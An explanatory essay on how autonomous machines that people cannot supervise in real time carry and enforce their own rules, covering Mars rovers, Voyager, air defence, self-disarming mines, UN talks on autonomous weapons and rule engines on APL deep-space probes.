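# Onboard rules for autonomous systems that people cannot supervise in real time

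## Why some machines must carry their rules with them

An onboard rule pairs a condition with an action that a machine must, may or must not take when the condition holds. The machine stores the rule and applies it without human input. A lift that stays put while its doors are open follows such a rule, but a mechanic can walk up to it and switch it off. Stepping in is much harder when the machine is a space probe, a rocket in flight, an air-defence battery facing an incoming missile, or a drone that has lost its radio link. Any limit people want to place on such a machine has to be on board before it is needed.

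Part of the subject is the engineering question of whether a rule takes effect at the motor or valve it is meant to control. The rest is closer to government, since somebody has to write the rules, somebody may want to change them later, and a new rule can conflict with an old one. For that reason, some researchers call the highest-ranking rules a machine carries its "constitution".

### Distance, speed and silence

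Mars is on average 225 million kilometres from Earth, and NASA gives that distance as the reason nobody can steer a rover there with a joystick. A radio signal, travelling at the speed of light, takes about twelve and a half minutes to cover it. Semafor's *NASA trials AI-powered driving of Mars rover* (2026) gives a maximum of 24 minutes each way, or 48 for a signal and its answer. *Key Differences in Operating a Rover on the Moon vs. Mars* gives a round trip of roughly 14 to 40 minutes, compared with a few seconds for the Moon. An operator who sees the rover heading for soft sand is therefore seeing where it was minutes ago. With a 48-minute delay, a rover moving at two metres a minute travels 96 metres between taking the picture and receiving the order to stop.

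Voyager 1, launched in 1977, is the extreme case because it has travelled farther than any other spacecraft. NASA confirmed that the probe passed one light-day from Earth, 25.9 billion kilometres, on 18 November 2026. A command now takes 24 hours to arrive, and the reply takes another 24. The mission team listens every day and sends commands once a week.

Over much shorter distances, speed can leave people too little time to supervise a machine. Military Times' *Patriot air defense interception is costly* (2026) describes how the Patriot, an American air-defence system, works. A radar detects an object, and the system calculates its speed, altitude and trajectory to determine whether it is likely to hit a base or a town. Once the decision to engage is made, a launcher fires an interceptor at the predicted meeting point. All of this has to happen before the missile lands. Suppose a ballistic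 missile travels at 1.5 kilometres a second and the radar first tracks it 75 kilometres away, leaving 50 seconds before impact. If tracking and identification take 15 seconds and the interceptor needs 20 to reach its target, a person has 15 seconds to understand the situation and decide whether to fire. Shorter warning causes problems even when the battery still fires in time. In The New Voice of Ukraine's *Patriot batteries struggle to down Russian ballistic missiles without U.S. alerts*, the aviation expert Valerii Romanenko says late satellite warnings from the United States make Ukraine use more interceptors on each attack, and each interceptor costs millions of dollars.

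Slow machines can be as hard to supervise as fast ones. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, a chapter on responsibility for autonomous weapons, points out that a person watching an underwater vehicle cross deep ocean at a few knots has nothing to look at, so their attention drifts. Swarms are also hard to supervise because nobody can follow that many machines at once, even when each moves at a comfortable pace.

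Contact can also be lost altogether. An enemy can jam a radio link by flooding its frequencies with noise, and a satellite can pass below the horizon. A satellite 500 kilometres up circles the Earth in about 95 minutes and stays in view of any one ground station for at most about twelve of them. Even the best-equipped operators lose contact without enemy interference. In October 2026 NASA's antennas failed to find Voyager 1 at two scheduled sessions 24 hours apart. The signal came back after 48 hours, before engineers had sent any command to deal with the problem, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026). One group of thrusters had gone offline and the backups had switched on, a swap that the onboard computers make automatically when they detect a fault. This fault protection also puts the craft into a stable configuration and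 pauses normal work until people can find out what happened. At the end of October it was still unclear whether fault protection had anything to do with the signal's return. On 14 November the probe's data stopped again, though its carrier signal kept arriving, and Tangermann (2026) reports in *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* that the team was still looking for the cause on 27 November.

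In all these situations, people have to make their judgements in advance. For weapons, Devitt proposes making this explicit in an "advance control directive", modelled on the document in which patients set out their treatment for a time when they can no longer decide. Commanders would first study the system in simulation, with fast decisions slowed down and slow missions sped up so that a person can follow them, and would then authorise what it may do. Devitt reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants people to keep supervising autonomous weapons effectively, and to be able to intervene and deactivate them in time, because people have trouble anticipating and limiting what these weapons do.

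The dispute is about how much the people who sign a directive can foresee. Devitt makes reasonable foresight of the consequences a condition of moral responsibility, so signatories can be responsible only for what they could reasonably have foreseen. Engineers who write a rule for a faulty thruster can probably foresee many of the consequences, since thrusters fail in a limited number of ways. A commander who writes a rule about targets can probably foresee fewer, because an enemy may learn the rule and change tactics to exploit it.

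### From a camera to a wheel

The Mars rover Perseverance is a real example of a path from sensor to actuator, the part that acts on the world, such as a wheel motor, thruster, control surface or fuze. On 8 and 10 December 2025 the rover drove two routes planned by a language model, which Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* identifies as the company's own Claude. The model planned the routes from pictures taken in orbit. Before the commands were sent to Mars, engineers ran them on a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, according to Business Today (2026). The plan left some of the steering to the rover. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* reconstructs the 246-metre drive of 10 December to show why the rover took one path over others. Its software used a height map of the ground ahead to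 compare several possible tracks.

As an invented example, the rover could have a rule that it must not drive on slopes steeper than 20 degrees. The cameras supply the sensor reading, and the software builds the height map from it. The planner compares the tracks and issues a command, such as to drive two metres forward on a certain heading. There is, or ought to be, an enforcement point between the planner and the motors, where something can still stop or replace the command. After that point, current flows and the wheels turn.

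The slope rule can sit at different places along this path, and it does quite different work at each.

A slope limit placed inside the planner works only as advice. Planners commonly score each track and choose the one with the lowest score, so the rule becomes a penalty on steep ground. Suppose a track scores one point per metre, plus 50 points if it crosses a slope above the limit. A ten-metre track over a 25-degree slope then scores 60 and a flat detour of 80 metres scores 80, so the planner takes the slope. It is working correctly, but it weighs the rule against other considerations, and here the shorter distance outweighs the penalty.

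A filter on the planner's output works differently. It reads the finished command, compares it with the map and throws out the steep track whatever its score, so that the planner has to come up with another. This is much stronger, on two conditions. Every command has to pass through the filter, including the ones from old maintenance routines that everybody has forgotten. The filter also needs sound information, and if it reads the same height map as the planner, one bad map will fool them both. (Runtime assurance is a filter that also takes the controls: a simple, verified monitor steers in place of the complex controller when the machine is about to cross a safety limit.)

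A physical interlock would be a tilt switch that cuts power to the wheel motors at 20 degrees. It works even if the computer has frozen, and map errors don't affect it because it measures the tilt of the rover itself. But it acts late, when the rover is already on the slope, and it also stops a rover that has tipped to 21 degrees from using its motors to back away. This is the strongest form of the rule, but also the hardest to repair if the rule turns out to be wrong, because nobody on Earth can send a correction to a switch.

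### What makes a rule constitutional

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) defines a constitution as a list of machine-readable rules that binds every agent, whoever built it. The paper is about buildings, where software from different vendors increasingly controls heating and energy use for tenants, owners and grid operators who want different things. Three other features of this constitution apply directly to a satellite or a drone.

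A constitution governs how lower rules are made. If "photograph the coast at noon" is an ordinary rule for a satellite, its constitution might say that "no new rule may point the camera at the Sun." A constitution is also harder to amend than ordinary rules. One operator might be able to change the photography schedule, while changing the camera rule requires two signatures and a week's delay. Something other than the system it binds has to enforce the constitution, because if the planner checks its own plans against the camera rule, a fault in the planner can also disable the check.

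All three features are required. The tilt switch is very hard to amend and independent of the planner, but it governs no other rules, so it is only an interlock.

Ghoroghi's reason for separating rules into levels comes from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who in 1962 distinguished the choice of rules from the choices people make within them. People who would disagree about a particular outcome may still agree on how to decide it, as long as none of them yet knows what their own position will be. Designers of a probe face similar uncertainty before launch because they cannot list the situations it will meet. Some rules will need to be easy to revise as the mission changes, while others should stay in place through temporary trouble in the control room. Ghoroghi sees the choice of level for each rule, and of how hard it should be to amend, as a design question that earlier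 work on rule-governed software can express but has no theory to answer.

The word "constitution" has another use in AI. Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic researchers published in 2022, has a language model criticise and revise its own answers against written principles during training. These principles shape how the model tends to behave. A constitution in Ghoroghi's sense applies while the system runs and determines what the system is permitted to do, however it tends to behave. Ghoroghi regards the two as complements. A model trained on good principles may still issue a bad command, and training provides no check to stop that command before it reaches the motor.

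Ghoroghi proposes enforcing a building's rules with a "digital twin", a running simulation of the building's physics that checks each command before it reaches an actuator. A command that breaks the rules "does not execute". Ghoroghi concedes that ordinary interlocks do this too, but the twin is also meant to be independent of every agent it checks, report its own uncertainty, and give whoever it blocks reasons and a way to appeal. Because the twin can be miscalibrated and its sensors can drift, it will sometimes block a good command or pass a bad one. Ghoroghi argues that an imperfect court is still different from no court. That seems right for a building, where an engineer can hear the appeal the next morning. Far from Earth, or with only 15 seconds to act, the chance to carry out a wrongly blocked command passes before anyone can review it.

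### Two rules and a drone

A survey drone might have two rules. It must never fly over the town, and it must fly straight home if it loses radio contact. On most days it can obey both.

Suppose the link drops while the town lies between the drone and its base. Flying straight home would break the rule against flying over the town. Hovering, landing or going around the town would break the rule that the drone must fly straight home when it loses the link. This is a situational conflict, because the drone can usually obey both rules but cannot do so from this position. A rule set is consistent if the machine can obey all of its rules together in every situation it can meet, so consistency depends on where the machine operates as much as on how the rules are worded. If the drone never works on the far side of the town, the same two rules are consistent. Engineers can use a program to search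 for positions where rules conflict before they load a new rule.

The drone is deadlocked when its rules forbid every available action, including doing nothing. It can also deadlock when its rules don't contradict each other. If it is told to hover until an operator confirms its route and the link then fails, it will hover until its battery runs out, because the confirmation cannot reach it.

Precedence is a fixed order that determines which rule applies when two conflict. If the town rule outranks the return rule, the drone stays away from the houses, but it still has no instruction about what to do instead. It needs a safe default, which is the action a machine takes when it refuses a command or no rule applies. The drone's default might be to land on the nearest open ground. Voyager's stable configuration is a default of this kind. A good default is not always available. An air-defence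 battery that holds fire cannot hit the wrong aircraft, but it may let a missile through to the people it is protecting.

The wording of the return rule matters more than it seems to, and temporal logic, the branch of logic that deals with order in time, has two words for the purpose. Picture the flight as a series of moments. "Always p" is true if p holds now and at every later moment. "Eventually p" is true if p holds now or at some later moment, at least once. The drone's rules could then read:

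- always (not over the town)
- always (if contact is lost, then eventually home)

The second rule no longer requires a straight line, so the drone can fly around the town, and the rules don't conflict if the battery lasts. But the second rule is now very hard to break. A monitor can detect a breach of the first rule as soon as the drone crosses the town boundary, but however long the drone hovers, it hasn't broken the second, because it might still go home later. Designers can deal with this by adding a deadline, such as getting home within 20 minutes, but the rules will conflict again if the detour takes 25.

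### What to ask of each machine

The same questions apply to mines, rockets, fighter jets and satellites, though they have little hardware in common. Who writes the rules: an engineer, a commander, a legislature or, more recently, a language model? Who can change them, and is the highest rule harder to change than the lowest? Before a rule is added, does anyone check that the code runs, that the rule agrees with the existing ones, or that it respects the rules above it? Is the rule applied as advice, as a filter or in the hardware?

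A faulty sensor reading can keep a rule from firing when the danger is real. It can also cause a false activation, in which the rule fires when there is no danger. A false activation may be the worse error if the rule shuts down an engine or sets off a charge.

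## Mines and torpedoes that must disarm themselves

States began writing onboard rules into international law in 1907, with Hague Convention VIII on sea mines. Drifting mines from the Russo-Japanese War had kept sinking merchant and fishing boats after the fighting ended in 1905. An automatic contact mine explodes when a ship hits it, no matter whose ship it is. The crew that laid the mine usually has no way to switch it off, so any limit on it has to be built into the mine.

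Article 1, in the official text that the U.S. State Department publishes, requires an unanchored contact mine to become harmless at most an hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring, and a torpedo once it has missed its target.

Each duty depends on an event that a simple mechanism can detect without having to identify a ship. A clock can measure the hour. The pull of the mooring cable can hold a switch closed, and if the cable snaps, the switch opens and disarms the mine. A torpedo can flood and sink at the end of its run. The one-hour rule also makes a mine's power to explode depend on somebody's control over it. AULA, a recent proposal, uses the same idea by making a machine's authority lapse without contact.

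Article 3 is much weaker. It requires states to do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless "within a limited time", but doesn't specify how long. As with the drone that must "eventually" fly home, a state can leave its mines live for a long time before anyone can show that it has broken the rule.

The convention applies only if every belligerent in a war has joined it, and the historical study *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that it has never strictly applied in any war since. The convention also leaves out modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism, noise or pressure without touching it. The study nevertheless concludes that the convention influenced customary law, which binds states through general practice even when they have signed no treaty.

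### Thirty days, then a dead battery

States made the rules on land mines much more exact in 1996, when they amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons. The strictest rules apply to anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from a distance, because nobody can reliably fence them off. *Amended Protocol II* counts a mine as "remotely delivered" if it arrives by artillery, missile, rocket, mortar or aircraft, but not if a land-based system throws it less than 500 metres.

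The UN's disarmament office summarises the duties in UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*. An army that lays anti-personnel mines by hand can choose between a marked, protected minefield and mines that disarm themselves. Scattered anti-personnel mines must always have both a self-destruction and a self-deactivation mechanism. (Scattered anti-vehicle mines need comparable mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", which leaves a good deal to the state that uses them.)

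Self-destruction means that a built-in mechanism destroys the mine, normally by setting it off. Self-deactivation means that the mine stops working because some essential component, such as a battery, has run down irreversibly. The protocol's Technical Annex sets a limit for each stage:

- No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days of being laid.
- With both mechanisms taken together, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

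Suppose an army scatters 1,000 mines and all of them activate. The rule allows up to 100 to remain on the ground after day 30, but only one to still work after day 120. If 100 remain, the batteries must therefore run down in at least 99 of them. In general, if *p* is the chance that self-destruction fails and *q* is the chance that the backup then fails too, the rule requires *p* × *q* ≤ 0.001. With *p* at its maximum of 0.1, *q* can be at most 0.01. A designer cannot simply test the two parts separately and multiply their failure rates, because one fault may disable both. For example, if the clock circuit also drains the battery, a break in it could stop the clock and leave the battery charged.

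A "mine-day" is one live mine for one day. In the worst case within the limits, 1,000 mines stay live for the first 30 days and 100 for the next 90, which makes 30,000 mine-days and then 9,000. Without either mechanism, the 1,000 mines would produce 120,000 mine-days over the same period and another 1,000 every day after that. The rule cuts the total by about two thirds in four months, and by far more over the years. But about three quarters of the danger it still permits falls in the first 30 days, before the self-destruction deadline.

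### Why a battery is hard to argue with

A timer or a battery is an effective limit on a fuze because it works without a camera, a radio link or any judgment about who is nearby, and an enemy cannot jam it. Like the tilt switch on the imaginary Mars rover, it acts directly on the hardware, after any decision that software could get wrong.

Self-destruction requires a running clock and a working detonator. If the clock stops, the mine stays armed. A flat battery, by contrast, disables an electrical fuze even if everything else in the mine has broken, so this safeguard doesn't depend on any part working. It doesn't protect against mines whose fuzes need no electricity, and one with a spring and a firing pin can stay dangerous for decades.

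Neither self-destruction nor self-deactivation enables a mine to distinguish a soldier from a child. Until the mechanism takes effect, the mine explodes under whoever steps on it, just as a mine without one would. A self-destructing mine explodes when its timer runs out, even if someone is standing beside it. A self-deactivated mine still contains its explosive, and deminers cannot see whether its battery has run down, so they must treat it as live.

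The limits in the Technical Annex are also standards for design and construction, and mines can fail more often in the field than on a test range. American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon put their failure rate at about 1 in 10,000, which would mean roughly a dozen failures. In 2002 the US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported that a contractor clearing one sector of Kuwait had found well over a thousand failed mines.

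That is about a hundred times the predicted number, and it is a minimum, because the contractor did not clear the other sectors. Even so, a failure rate of one or two per cent would be well inside the protocol's 10% limit. The count is good evidence against the Pentagon's figure for self-destruction but not much evidence about the backup, because the mines' batteries may have run down and the count doesn't show how many could still explode.

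### States that are taking mines back

These numbers had stopped mattering much to most countries because the 1997 mine-ban treaty (the Ottawa Convention) forbids all anti-personnel mines, including those that destroy themselves. That has changed on Russia's borders, where Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine declared in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and a state cannot complete its withdrawal during a war.

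All six countries are still parties to Amended Protocol II, so the 30-day and 120-day limits now restrict them in practice if they scatter anti-personnel mines. But the protocol lets an army lay mines by hand along a border with no timer if it fences, marks and monitors the area. Civilians there may well depend on a fence and a patrol for protection, rather than on anything on board the mine.

### From mines to weapons that select targets

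The environment triggers a mine, so the user does not know or choose the specific target, or the exact time and place of the attack. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study for a Stockholm peace research institute and the Red Cross, identifies this as the core problem with autonomous weapons. It recommends combining limits on the weapon, limits on its surroundings, and human supervision. The mine protocol uses the first two, with a timer on the mine and a fence to limit who can come near it.

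The UN talks on autonomous weapons have taken place since 2014 under the CCW, the parent treaty of the mine protocol. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings on a shared draft. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The draft would prohibit systems whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of armed conflict requires.

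The draft's more detailed provisions are closer to onboard rules. States "should" limit the types of target, the duration and geographical scope of an operation, and the number of attacks a system can make by itself. They should confine the system to a defined perimeter and to military objects, and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. They should ensure that somebody can deactivate it in time, that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, or both.

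A weapon can enforce some of these limits much more reliably than others. A clock can enforce a limit on duration, as in a mine, and a counter can enforce a limit on the number of attacks. To enforce a limit on area, the weapon must determine its location, and an enemy can jam or falsify satellite navigation. A limit on target types is harder still to enforce, because the weapon has to recognise what its sensors detect. This limit has the most to offer civilians, but it also depends most on the part of the machine likely to make mistakes. If the weapon misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier, for example, a rule that allows attacks only on military vehicles will not prevent the attack.

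The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In a United Nations transcript of that day's session, the chair explains that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. It covers a weapon that chooses its own targets from a general class. The chair distinguishes such a class from a particular formation that the attack's planners have chosen themselves.

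According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The final compromise does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, predictability or reliability. France noted afterwards that it also lacks limits on a system changing its own mission parameters. This is a serious gap for any onboard rule, since a limit on duration or area has little effect if the system can rewrite it during the mission.

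### Whether the limits should be law

Russia argued against new restrictions at a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate said that existing law already applies fully to autonomous weapons, that they can reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. Türkiye had already said that the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding treaty, and that human control need not be constant or direct. India wanted more time for deliberation and warned against stigmatising the technology. The United States, which governs its own autonomous weapons through a Pentagon directive, asked for further work on how existing law applies and for voluntary exchanges between states.

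Austria replied that another round of discussion would settle nothing, and that leaving the matter to each country would produce many different interpretations. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. South Africa also wanted negotiations, but only within the CCW, where the major military powers take part. In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) went further than the experts' draft. It proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature.

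The history of mines gives some support to both camps. Armies already had a general duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians before 1996, but that duty did not specify how long a scattered mine could remain live. The 1996 protocol set numerical limits that an engineer can test, which counts against Russia's claim that existing law is enough. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the stricter mine-ban treaty, and some of the countries that did join have left under military pressure. A strong treaty on autonomous weapons could also fail to attract major powers and lose members.

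By September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that favoured negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. In October, 163 states supported a UN resolution that called for negotiations on an instrument, according to the Red Cross statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Ukraine had suspended its obligations under the mine ban, but LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that it was among the states that supported or would accept a new protocol.

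The CCW decides by consensus, so a majority is not enough. Before the Review Conference of 16 to 20 November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. The proposal failed, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The conference instead gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Any one of the 128 parties will be able to block that recommendation too.

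## Rule engines on deep-space probes

A space probe can carry hundreds of rules that engineers on Earth rewrite during the flight, whereas a self-destructing mine carries only one or two, which nobody changes after it leaves the factory. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) has put the same basic kind of rule engine on its NASA spacecraft, including probes to Mercury, Pluto and the Sun, since the 1990s.

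Engineers at the Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) used to write any automatic behaviour directly into the flight software. *APL Spacecraft Autonomy* (Cancro, 2010) describes how ACE, a solar observatory launched in 1997, separated the rules from the software. Each rule became an entry in a fixed slot of memory, and a general program read the entries and applied them. The programmers could then finish the software before anyone had settled all the rules.

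### From a reading to a command

The engine monitors telemetry, the readings a spacecraft produces about itself, such as voltages, temperatures and switch positions. At regular intervals it checks its rules by comparing these readings with stored limits. If a rule's condition stays true for a set number of checks, the rule "fires" and the engine runs a stored sequence of commands, known as a macro. The commands might cut power to an instrument, switch to a spare computer or turn the craft.

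*TIMED Autonomy System* (Harvey, 2003) describes a simple rule used on TIMED, a satellite that studies the upper atmosphere. If the main supply voltage is below 27 volts or the battery pressure is below 300 pounds per square inch, the satellite starts switching off equipment to save power.

The waiting time protects against false activations. Suppose the engine checks a sensor once a second and one reading in a hundred is wrong, at random. A rule that fires on a single bad reading would go off by mistake about every 100 seconds, while one that needs five in a row would do so about once in 300 years, because the chance of five together is one in ten billion. This protection fails if the sensor sticks, since every reading is then wrong. Some probes also have little time to wait. MESSENGER, the laboratory's Mercury orbiter, could survive only very briefly with its sunshade pointing the wrong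 way, according to *The Application of APL Systems Engineering Discriminators to NASA Missions* (Kusnierkiewicz and Fountain, 2011).

A component's power draw is a better sign of a fault than its current, because a healthy component's current can change a good deal as the supply voltage varies, while its power is steadier. The asteroid probe NEAR tested the current, but MESSENGER's rules could multiply current by voltage and test the power.

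TIMED could already do this with a general formula. Its telemetry consisted of raw sensor counts, so the engine also had to convert the units. If the current is *ax* + *b* for a raw reading *x*, and the voltage is *cy* + *d* for a raw reading *y*, then the power is *acxy* + *adx* + *bcy* + *bd*. Engineers only had to send up those four coefficients and a limit. In Harvey's example, the satellite switches to the spare flight computer if the main one draws more than 14 watts.

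These rules mostly respond to trouble after it has begun, so they are not filters. TIMED had something closer to a filter in its guidance software, which avoided a zone around the Sun when turning the satellite. That protection did not operate in safe mode, so another response had to put the instruments into a safe configuration before the satellite entered that mode. TIMED also had a low-voltage cut-off in hardware. Two software checks acted at higher voltages, so that the satellite would reach the cut-off only if both had failed to fix the problem.

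### One complete rule

Parker Solar Probe, which launched in 2018, carries a particle detector named EPI-Hi. NASA's *SPP Spacecraft Autonomy* (2015), a description of the design before launch, sets out a rule that gives the detector one second chance after certain faults. In plain words, it reads:

```
IF    EPI-Hi is off
AND   its fault count is exactly 1
AND   the craft is in a mode that allows science
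AND   both amplifiers of the high-speed transmitter are off
FOR   at least 1 minute
THEN  add 1 to the fault count and start EPI-Hi's power-on sequence
```

If the detector draws too much power, a different rule switches it off at once and raises the fault count from 0 to 1. After a minute, the second-chance rule fires, raises the count to 2 and starts warming the detector. Once the detector is warm enough, another rule turns it on. If it draws too much power again, the count goes to 3. The second-chance condition is now false, so the detector stays off until people intervene. Without the count, a broken detector could keep switching on and off for the rest of the pass around the Sun.

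Engineers also limit each rule's effect by specifying how many times it may fire, whether it starts switched on, and what priority its commands have if several sequences run together. Which equipment a rule turns off can depend on the probe's distance from the Sun. If an instrument and the high-speed transmitter are on together far from the Sun, the instruments lose power. Within 0.25 astronomical units of the Sun, a quarter of the Earth's distance, the transmitter loses power and the instruments stay on, because they do the mission's main work there.

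NASA's plan gave the people responsible for each part of the craft a say in the rules. Each team in charge of a limit, such as a maximum temperature, had to approve the document that recorded it.

### When rules began to control other rules

Cancro's counts show how quickly the systems grew, and then apparently shrank:

| Spacecraft | Launch | Built to study | Rules |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| ACE | 1997 | Solar activity | 64 |
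| NEAR | 1996 | Asteroid Eros | 165 |
| TIMED | 2001 | Upper atmosphere | 256 |
| CONTOUR | 2002 | Comets | 259 |
| MESSENGER | 2004 | Mercury | 208 |
| New Horizons | 2006 | Pluto | 126 |
| STEREO | 2006 | The Sun | 156 |

(NEAR launched before ACE, and Kusnierkiewicz and Fountain trace the engine to NEAR. Cancro treats ACE's simpler rules as the first generation.)

The early growth came partly from harder missions and partly from convenience. Once engineers had a flexible tool for handling faults, they also used it for routine jobs. Onboard and ground automation cut the staff needed to operate the TIMED satellite by about two thirds, and operators needed to check it only once a day. This saved money but meant that the satellite might have to handle a fault alone for up to 24 hours.

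As responses became more complicated, the laboratory let rules switch other rules on and off. A rule that detected a fault could enable a group of rules to deal with it, depending on the state of the craft, while irrelevant rules stayed off. The laboratory also added priorities, so that the response to a serious fault could interrupt a routine task.

To tell what a rule would do, people now had to know which other rules had fired before it. Ten rules that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible combinations, and 20 have more than a million. Simple rules that are each sensible alone can also work against each other. One might turn off a heater to save the battery while another turns it back on to stop the fuel freezing. Together they could switch the heater on and off until the battery ran down.

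MESSENGER had fewer rules than CONTOUR, but they were harder to check for conflicts. Each rule could contain up to 32 conditions. Cancro reports an average of 10.2 terms per rule, compared with 2.4 on CONTOUR, for a total of about 2,120 terms against 620. Kusnierkiewicz and Fountain say the number of possible paths made it extremely difficult to establish that the rules did not conflict. The only way to be sure was to test every path, and the engineers did not realise how much work this would take until they were writing the rules, so they cut some before launch.

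New Horizons' designers responded by using fewer and simpler rules. The laboratory also developed ExecSpec, which replaced lists of rules with diagrams. A diagram shows each state a component can be in and the events that move it from one state to another, so a systems engineer can follow the behaviour without reading code. The spacecraft carries a general program that runs the diagrams, and operators can upload new ones. Engineers could also give a diagram to a model checker, a program that searches all the states of a model for any that break a requirement. On a model of STEREO's rules, it checked up to one requirement per second, while people had needed about 14 staff hours for each. But a model checker can examine only what the model contains, and Cancro warns that large models can be too big for it to check.

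The 2015 design for Parker Solar Probe still has room for 768 rules and 1,024 macros. Cancro was premature in thinking that letting rules control each other had been the beginning of the end for rule-based systems, and in expecting the laboratory's next mission to use ExecSpec. The old approach has an advantage here because engineers already know the engine well and can add a rule without redesigning the rest.

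### Changing a rule after launch

From NEAR's generation onwards, operators could change rules in flight because rules, limits and macros are stored as data, separate from the software that runs them. New Horizons' operators did this often, updating its rule system nine times in roughly the first two years after launch (Bauer, 2008, *Lights-Out Scenario Testing for the New Horizons Autonomous Operations Subsystem*). By 2023 the probe had about 170 rules, up from 126 (Hersman, Rogers and colleagues, 2023, *The New Horizons Spacecraft*).

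Other parts of a spacecraft's behaviour are harder to amend. On TIMED, engineers used rules for things they expected to change and built other functions into the processors. The software that pointed the satellite in safe mode was built in because the rule engine didn't run in the lowest safe modes. This practical choice made the most basic protection the hardest to alter, which is a little like a constitution. However, people checked new rules against higher principles in reviews and tests, because nothing on board did so.

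The TIMED project held its reviews as half-day meetings spread over several weeks. An independent "red team" questioned the engineers and had time between meetings to think of further objections. For later reviews, the project brought in operators from other missions. Engineers then spent about 200 hours testing on the spacecraft itself, where they tried every macro and more than 90% of the rules. When they could not safely create the condition for a rule, they tested the rule in a simulator and ran a modified version on the spacecraft to check that it produced the right response. They also triggered several rules at once, and paired safety rules with others that might undo their effects.

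Bauer describes two levels of testing for New Horizons. A unit test checks one behavior, such as whether a low voltage triggers the right rule. A full scenario puts the simulated spacecraft into a particular state, introduces a fault and follows the whole response. A rule may pass its unit test and still fail in a scenario because another rule has already switched off the component it needs.

The laboratory uses "lights out" to describe work that runs unattended. Bauer's lights-out method separated the starting state from the fault, so engineers could combine them freely instead of writing each scenario from scratch. With 28 faults and ten starting states, they would have 280 possible tests. The method also reduced the staff time for each test. This is a large improvement, but it cannot make the testing complete. Kusnierkiewicz and Fountain put the number of combinations of operating modes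 on New Horizons at more than two trillion, which would take over 60,000 years to test at one per second.

### Nine days without a retreat

Safe mode is the usual last resort. On New Horizons, the rules stop the running command sequence and point the craft towards Earth or the Sun, and the craft then waits for instructions. This suits a spacecraft in orbit, such as MESSENGER at Mercury, because it can lose a day and make most of the missed observations later.

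New Horizons had one chance to observe Pluto up close, on 14 July 2015. A signal took nine hours to travel to Earth and back, so a probe that stopped to wait for help could miss its observations. Engineers loaded different rules for the nine days around the flyby. Rogers and Flanigan, in *New Horizons Encounter Rehearsal Planning and Execution*, describe an "encounter state" in which the rules would repair faults where possible and keep the observations going. The programme included 371 turns to new targets, and both main computers held a permanent copy of it.

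Hersman and colleagues report that the main processors have reset about once a year, ten times as often as engineers predicted. At that rate, the chance of a reset in any nine-day period is about 2.5%, and under the ordinary rules, one reset could have ended the mission's most valuable observations.

In the encounter state, completing the observations took priority over retreating to safety, the reverse of the usual order. If the command to leave the encounter state failed, a timer would end it and send the craft into safe mode. The designers also prepared a shortcut for a fault just before the start, so that operators could quickly put the probe into the encounter state and join the observation sequence at the right moment.

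The team rehearsed in space, running 22 hours of observations in 2012 and the full nine-day sequence in 2013. To make the pointing realistic, they changed the guidance system's clock settings to 2015. But they kept the ordinary safe-mode rules, because a rehearsal was not worth risking the spacecraft. They also added a temporary rule that put the probe into safe mode if its guidance computer reset. Such a reset would not normally require safe mode, but during the rehearsal it would have returned the computer to the real date in the middle of a sequence written for 2015.

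This was a sensible choice. The rehearsals gave good evidence that the probe could make the turns and take the pictures in time, but much less evidence about the special rules, which would matter only if something went wrong at Pluto.

### The fourth of July

Mission control lost contact with New Horizons on 4 July 2015, ten days before its Pluto flyby. The outage lasted from 1:54 p.m. to 3:15 p.m. Eastern time, according to Astronomy's *NASA's New Horizons to return to normal science operations after spacecraft anomaly*. The main computer had been receiving a large set of commands while it compressed earlier pictures. In PBS's *New Horizons Hits Speed Bump, Resumes Stride* (2015), the project manager Glen Fountain says the two jobs were more than the processor could handle.

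The onboard rules switched New Horizons to its backup computer. They also put the probe into safe mode because it was not yet in its encounter state, as the mission team explains in The Planetary Society's *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*. The backup computer then began transmitting to Earth. Engineers found the signal when they expected it, worked out what had happened, and loaded the flyby commands onto the main computer in time for the planned start on 7 July.

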